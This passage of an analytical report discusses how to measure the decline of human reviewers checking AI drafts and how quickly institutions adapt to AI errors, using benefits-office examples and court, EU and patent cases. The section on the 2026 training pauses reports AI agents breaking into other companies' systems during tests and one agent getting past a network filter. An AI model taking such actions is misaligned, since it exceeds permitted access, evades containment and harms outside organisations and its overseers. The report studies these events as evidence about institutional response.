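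Testing reviewers with seeded drafts also affects applicants. It takes time away from real drafts, and letting a seeded refusal reach a real person by mistake would be inexcusable.

### Estimating errors from two reviewers

Another method needs no planted errors. Two reviewers check the same drafts without seeing each other's marks, and the overlap between the errors they find shows roughly how many they both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and then counting how many marked ones are in the next catch.

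Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24 errors, or 75%. If she finds 75% of all errors, her 30 imply a total of 40:

estimated errors = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors, so about four remain undetected. The estimated detection rates are 75% for the first reviewer and 60% for the second. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the total could be anywhere from roughly 36 to 45 errors because of chance.

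The method is slow when errors are rare. At an error rate of 2%, the two reviewers would have to check 2,000 drafts each to come across 40 errors, and the second set of checks would take 400 hours. Someone also has to confirm that each reported error is real.

The main weakness is that the reviewers may miss the same errors. Suppose there were 60 errors, including 20 that neither reviewer could have found because the decisive fact was missing from the file. Their results would be the same and the estimate would still be 40, but their real detection rates would be 50% and 40%. Shared blind spots bias the estimate of the total downward and make the reviewers' detection rates look higher than they are. However, if one reviewer concentrates on sums and the other on legal reasoning, their findings will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

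Shared blind spots are a particular problem for measuring decline because they can hide it. Suppose that, a year after the earlier example, the reviewers check a new batch that also contains 40 errors, but both have become blind to the same half of them, perhaps because they have adapted to AI-typical text. They now find 15 and 12 errors, with nine in common, so the formula gives a total of 20 and the estimated detection rates are still 75% and 60%. The office would conclude that its reviewers were as good as ever and that the AI was making half as many errors, when the AI had not changed and the reviewers' true detection rates had halved.

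Planted errors can reveal whether two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, because the office knows how many planted errors there are. If both reviewers miss the same ones more often than independent mistakes would explain, their estimate of the number of real errors is probably too low.

#### Errors that surface later

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects they find in AI-generated research work. For each output, a company would note whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found and how serious they were. It would then report the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to surface.

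The benefits office could do the same with appeals and complaints. These reveal errors that harmed real applicants, so nobody can object that the errors are unrealistic. But last month's decisions will look better than last year's, because their errors have had less time to be found. The office should compare both after the same interval, say six months. It would still miss errors in the cases of applicants who never appeal or complain.

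### Separating the possible causes

Even a perfectly measured fall in detection doesn't show whether reviewers are tired, trust the AI more, have lost skill or have adapted to AI output. Study design affects which of these causes an office can tell apart.

A before-and-after study compares the same reviewers before and after they start using the AI. It costs little to run, but anything else that changed in the same months, such as a new income rule, could explain the result, as the dispute over the Polish colonoscopy study showed.

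In a staggered introduction, several offices start using the AI in random order, perhaps one every two months. In any month, the offices still waiting show what would have happened without it. Managers may accept this readily because every office eventually gets the AI. But no office stops using it, so the study can't measure recovery unless it adds periods without AI.

Randomised exposure gives the most information. Researchers randomly assign reviewers to spend 20%, 50% or 80% of their time on AI drafts for three months, and the rest writing decisions by hand. The groups then swap. This design provides the variation needed to estimate both λ and ρ. Six reviewers would be far too few, so several offices would have to take part. The analysis also has to allow for effects that carry over between phases.

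None of the designs identifies the cause by itself, because more time with AI usually means more trust, less practice and more AI text all at once. Each needs additional tests:

| Possible cause | Additional test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Seeds at random times of day, with breaks at random times | Detection falls during the day and returns after a break or overnight |
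| Growing trust | An accurate report on the AI's recent errors, shown to a random half of reviewers | Hits and false alarms both rise soon after the report |
| Loss of skill | Some cases decided from the file, without a draft | Unaided decisions get worse and improve only with practice |
| Adaptation to AI output | The same errors in AI-typical drafts and in drafts written by people | Detection falls mainly in the AI-typical drafts |

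Researchers can run the fatigue test even in a before-and-after study, by comparing each reviewer's work in the morning with her own work in the afternoon. They can add the report on AI errors to any design, because they choose at random who sees it. To measure loss of skill, they need people who did not use the AI during the same months, which a staggered introduction provides. Adaptation is the hardest to isolate, because it requires the three-month experiment described earlier, with AI-written and human-written drafts.

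Naito's preprint also recommends that reviewers regularly switch to a different type of AI-assisted task, because switching "resets the supervisor's internal deviation criteria". Researchers could test this by comparing reviewers who switch to another kind of AI-written decision with reviewers who switch to work without any AI. If Naito is right, the two groups should recover about equally well. If only the second group recovers, the benefit came from time away from AI text or practice at deciding cases, not from the switch itself.

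#### A trap in the sensitivity formula

The sensitivity formula used so far, z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), assumes that wrong and sound drafts vary equally in how suspicious they look. That may be false, since some errors are obvious and others are very hard to notice.

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, instructed 31 security officers to be more or less ready to flag a bag. The simple measure fell when officers became readier to object, although their ability should have stayed the same. Earlier studies of similar tasks had suggested that a measure that gives the false-alarm term a weight of about 0.6 is more valid:

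z(hit rate) − 0.6 · z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose this also holds for benefits drafts. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of sound drafts comes to trust the AI more, and now rejects only 3% of sound drafts. If her ability hasn't changed, she will catch about 69% of errors. The simple formula would show her sensitivity rising from 2.1 to 2.4, so the office would think she had become more skilled. Growing trust could therefore hide a real loss of skill. The weight for text could be quite different from 0.6. Researchers could estimate it by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision.

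### Rates from other occupations

Airport screeners, like reviewers, must decide on every item. EU rules limit them to 20 minutes of continuous screening, but the evidence that performance declines rapidly is weak. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which 71 professional screeners worked for an hour, either without stopping or with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Sensitivity did not fall in either group, and breaks made no difference to detection, but screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

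In a four-month field study at an airport, some screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they had to examine many images per minute. Buser cites an earlier study of sessions of up to 30 minutes, in which the hit rate fell by two percentage points, again only under a high workload.

These results suggest that the performance of a benefits reviewer with 12 minutes per draft may not decline much within an hour, while that of one who rushes might. They provide little evidence about recovery, because the rested and unrested screeners did equally well, so there was no decline to recover from. They also cover only minutes, whereas λ and ρ in the model describe changes over weeks.

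*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of hospital software's warnings about dangerous prescriptions. This well-known figure is less useful here because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them can be right. The override rate therefore doesn't measure how often doctors miss real dangers, and a single figure can't show change over time.

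Computer security warnings offer better evidence about recovery. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) measured people's attention to repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined during the week but partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people became less likely to heed warnings about phone app permissions, and the decline was slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. The rates probably don't transfer to reviewers, because a draft takes minutes to read rather than seconds. Partial overnight recovery is still worth looking for, and an office could find it by comparing seeds from early Monday with seeds from early Friday.

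*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined the results of 53 publications on skills that people had stopped using altogether. The average loss grew from almost nothing just after training to 1.4 standard deviations, a large decline, after more than a year without practice. A reviewer would probably lose less, because she still reads files and applies the rules every day.

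Park and colleagues fitted forgetting rates that differ widely between occupations. The rate is 0.002 a month for airline pilots' situational awareness and 0.02 a week for colonoscopy, which is more than 40 times as high when both are expressed in the same unit. The pilots' rate is a rough guess, because Park and colleagues took the share of pilots who failed a simulator task and treated it as the share of skill that every pilot had lost.

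The colonoscopy rate is about 0.004 per working day, a fifth of the λ in the invented benefits office example. If the office used this rate and left the other numbers unchanged, the model would predict a long-run detection rate of 0.68 instead of 0.49, with about 1.2 wrong decisions a day getting past reviewers instead of 1.8. To find out which prediction was closer, the office would need about 100 seeds after detection had settled, which would take 14 working days at 7.2 seeds a day.

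## How could the speed of institutional adaptation be measured?

Institutional adaptation means changes to the rules, procedures and standards that reviewers work under. For example, if reviewers in the benefits office keep missing the same kind of error, the office can require a phone call to the former employer, or a court can order it to reopen old cases. Such adaptation is separate from the hypothesis that a reviewer gets used to AI text. Naito argues that institutions adapt too slowly to rescue human review, but does not measure their speed.

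### Gradual correction and sudden shocks

Naito writes the conventional view of how society controls a technology as:

rate of change of V = F(V) − g(E)

V is the volume of AI output, and F(V) is the push from competition and falling costs. E is the accumulated number of errors, and g(E) is the penalty for them, such as lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost reputation. Under gradual correction, each error that comes to light raises the penalty a little, until it balances the push and output levels off. The simplest penalty of this kind, with a constant cost k per error, is:

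g(E) = k · E

Naito expects a threshold instead:

g(E) ≈ 0 when E < E_critical

g(E) → ∞ when E ≥ E_critical

At first, reviewers overlook errors, nobody bears the consequences, and output grows while everyone believes the system is safe. Then one serious incident prompts people to look for similar errors, and lawsuits and regulators abruptly force output down. New rules come later, when errors are already building up in another field. Naito accepts that car accidents led to traffic laws and air crashes to flight recorders, but argues that building factories and testing engines slowed those technologies enough that lawmakers could just about keep up.

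The equations need some repair. If E includes every past error, it can never fall, so even the gradual penalty would keep rising and output would shrink instead of levelling off. E therefore has to mean recent or uncorrected errors. Hidden errors also don't create a threshold by themselves. If people detect a constant 5% of errors, the gradual penalty is a twentieth as strong, but it still rises with each error. A sudden jump in the penalty has to come from something else, such as the search that follows a scandal.

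### How many errors stay hidden?

Naito's argument depends on detected errors being far fewer than actual ones. As evidence, the preprint cites Asgari and colleagues (2025), who found invented statements at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45% in AI summaries of clinical notes. These figures measure how often the AI was wrong, not how many of its errors hospital staff would have missed.

An institution can estimate the hidden errors by rechecking a random sample of closed cases, or by comparing two independent reviewers. The invented benefits office makes 45,000 decisions a year, and 180 are wrong. Suppose successful appeals reveal nine of them. If the office rechecked 1,000 cases and found four errors, the total for the year could be from about 50 to 460, so appeals might be revealing between 2% and 18% of errors. Rechecking 10,000 cases and finding 40 errors would narrow the estimated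 share revealed by appeals to roughly 4% to 7%, but at 12 minutes each this would take 2,000 hours.

### Output and rules have no common unit

According to Naito, the gap between the speed of technology, V, and the speed of institutional adaptation, S, eventually grows without limit, because V accelerates while institutions can change only so fast. Calculating this gap requires a common unit, but V might be measured in an office's drafts per day and S in a parliament's laws per year. Exponential growth will eventually exceed steady growth at any conversion rate a researcher chooses, but whether institutions are behind today depends entirely on that rate.

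Institutions also don't have to add rules as fast as AI produces outputs, since correcting one shared rule fixes every draft that uses it. They do have to keep up with new kinds of error, which may appear much more slowly than new drafts.

Time is a better basis for comparison, because researchers can date events on both sides:

| Delay | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first known error of a given kind | The first report of it to someone who could act |
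| Rule-making | That report | A binding rule that addresses the error |
| Changed practice | The date the rule takes effect | A fall of at least half in the practice the rule targets |

Researchers should settle these definitions before they look at the cases. A memo to staff, a judge's order and a national law are all rules, and a researcher who chooses among them afterwards can make almost any institution look fast or slow.

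The delays can then be compared with the time in which output doubles:

growth in output during the delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

In some of the fields where Naito counted preprints, output grew fourfold in three years, doubling every 18 months. A rule that took 18 months would arrive when output had doubled, and one that took 54 months would arrive when it had grown eightfold. If the delay and the doubling time stay constant, institutions always trail by the same factor. That factor grows only if delays lengthen or output doubles faster, and researchers could check for both.

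### Problems that still have no rule

Some problems still have no rule when a study ends. Leaving them out makes institutions look faster than they are, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing.

Suppose researchers follow ten problems from the day of detection. Six received a rule after 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30 months. The other four have gone 10, 15, 24 and 36 months without one. The median delay for the six completed cases is 10 months. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, also counts each unfinished case for as long as it has been observed. At 12 months, for instance, one of the six problems still under observation without a rule receives one, so the estimated share without a rule falls by a sixth. Repeating this calculation each time a problem receives a rule gives a median delay of 20 months, twice the median for the completed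 cases alone.

The method assumes that unfinished cases resemble other cases that have waited as long. It also needs a separate category for problems that an existing rule covers, because those problems may never lead to a new rule.

### Testing for a threshold

A single case can't distinguish a threshold from a gradual response. A law either exists or doesn't, so its arrival looks sudden even if pressure had been rising steadily for years. Researchers need many comparable institutions with different numbers of detected errors. These invented results show the two patterns:

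| Errors detected in an office | Offices that change their procedure, gradual response | Offices that change their procedure, threshold response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 6 to 10 | 20% | 3% |
| 11 to 15 | 30% | 4% |
| 16 to 20 | 40% | 91% |

A curve with a freely placed jump will fit almost any set of past cases fairly well, so the fairer test is to fit both curves to half of the offices and see which better predicts the other half. Even then, a smooth average can hide thresholds. If some offices act after five errors and others after 20, the combined figures will rise gradually although each office changes suddenly. Following the same offices over several years would reveal these sudden changes.

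The size of the response matters too. Naito's function implies that small failures bring almost no penalty, so regular small fines for small failures would be evidence against the function.

### Fabricated citations in court

In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a document on 1 March 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers told the court on 15 March that they could not find them, and on 22 June the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Meanwhile, on 30 May, a federal judge in Texas, Brantley Starr, began requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-written text in their filings.

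Detection took 14 days, and the first rule came 76 days later, although Starr may not have been responding to this case. The court imposed the fine under a rule that long predated ChatGPT. Other courts were slower or chose not to act. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a certification rule in November 2023 and dropped it in June 2024. A study of new rules would therefore record either a delay of a few months or no rule at all, depending on the court.

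Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, collects court decisions about fabricated AI material in his database *AI Hallucination Cases*. By late May 2025 it contained 10 decisions from 2023, 37 from 2024 and 73 from the first five months of 2025. The share of filings with false citations could have fallen even as these numbers rose, because more lawyers were using AI and more people were looking for fabrications. Researchers could measure that share by drawing a random sample of filings from each year and having a program check whether every cited case exists.

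The $5,000 fine is evidence against the idea that the penalty stays near zero until a disaster occurs. The continued rise in cases fits Naito's account better, since neither fines nor new rules stopped the problem. But invented citations are unusually likely to be caught in court, because an opponent has a strong incentive to check them and can do so in minutes. An invented reason in a benefits letter could go unnoticed for much longer.

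### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than 39 months later. Most duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. If output doubled every 18 months, it would grow about 21-fold in that time.

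This is the clearest evidence of slow adaptation among the four cases. The delay between rule and changed practice hasn't ended, because the Act's main duties don't apply yet. But the Act is a poor test of how institutions respond to errors. The Commission proposed it as a precaution, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, so there is no detected error from which to measure a response time.

The amendment shows that the EU can legislate faster. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, about eight months later and six days before the original deadline. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026. A parliament evidently works faster when its members think a matter is urgent, and much of the urgency here was about a postponement. Naito treats procedure and consensus-building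 as the limit on institutional speed, but a lack of political will may limit it more.

### The Japanese patent surge

Japanese patent filings did jump in December 2025, which Naito says overwhelmed human examiners, but the evidence so far shows one extraordinary month rather than accelerating output. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) puts the December total at 82,197, compared with 30,507 in November. Filings dropped back to 20,776 in January, and the total for January to March 2026 was only 0.3% higher than a year earlier. From January to November 2025, filings had not grown either, at 276,119 against 276,289 in the same months of 2024, according to an earlier release from the office.

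The extra work had not reached the examiners by March either. Japan examines an application only if someone requests it, and applicants have three years to do so. Requests were 1.4% lower than a year earlier in December and 3.1% lower over the next three months. A backlog could still develop by the end of 2028. Herrera and Criado estimate in *AI and the patent system* that a thorough assessment takes at least half an hour. At that minimum, assessing the roughly 51,600 applications above the December 2024 level would take about 25,800 hours.

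The cause is also unclear. Herrera and Criado describe large-scale AI drafting as a theory that has spread because there is no convincing official explanation. Naito rules out an influx of new applicants because their number can't plausibly triple in a month, but filings can surge without new applicants if one company files thousands of applications. Sonoda & Kobayashi's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026) reports that the number of published applications from the technology group SoftBank rose from 252 in 2023 to 10,600 in 2025, and had already reached 18,315 in 2026. The bulletin does not attribute the December filings to SoftBank, and patent offices normally publish applications only after 18 months, so the source of the surge may not be public until mid-2027. One company could still have used AI to produce the surge, but the patent office could deal with that more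 easily than with a surge from thousands of unfamiliar applicants.

Nobody has identified an error or a new rule in this episode, so it cannot be used to measure any of the three delays. It does show that volume can change within a month, faster than almost any institution could respond, and can fall again without a new rule.

The same office provides a better measurement of how rules change practice. In April 2022 it banned "multi-multi" claims, which refer to several other patent claims in a complicated way, partly to reduce the burden on examiners. Sonoda & Kobayashi report that about 65% of applications contained such claims before the ban and about 2.6% did in 2025. Practice therefore changed almost completely within four years, and perhaps much sooner, but their bulletin gives no figures for the years between. The rule was easy to follow because a free program can find the forbidden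 claims before anyone files, an aid that a rule requiring reviewers to read more carefully would lack.

### The training pauses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Detection therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, and the response took at most 29 more.

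Anthropic's errors took longer to become public. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By 31 August, it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

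These cases support sudden correction over long delays, because both companies stopped some of their work outright within weeks of a serious incident. They also suggest that the threshold, if there is one, can be well below catastrophe. But a company can pause its own training with one decision, whereas a legislature needs a majority, and a temporary pause is not a lasting rule. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network filter on 20 September, and that the company had announced a much broader pause by 25 September. The second response was faster, but OpenAI needed it because the earlier changes had not prevented another escape.

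None of these incidents involved a reviewer who approved plausible but wrong text. An intrusion leaves traces that investigators can follow and a victim who notices it. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about how quickly anyone would discover thousands of slightly wrong medical summaries.

### Why visible incidents mislead

The dates in all four cases are easy to find because the cases attracted wide attention. Such cases make detection look faster than it is, because they exclude errors that nobody has discovered. A list of AI incidents compiled in 2022 would have left out Cigna's system for rejecting claims, although the company had used it for about a decade.

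Well-known cases also make correction look more sudden. Newspapers don't report it when an office notices three wrong letters, changes a template and apologises. A researcher who collects only scandals will therefore find thresholds in every case, even if most institutions correct most problems gradually.

To avoid both biases, researchers should choose the institutions before they know what went wrong there. They could draw 200 offices at random from a public register of AI systems, recheck a sample of each office's decisions every year, and record every change in procedure, however small. Offices with many errors and no change, which a collection of famous incidents leaves out, would be the best evidence for Naito.
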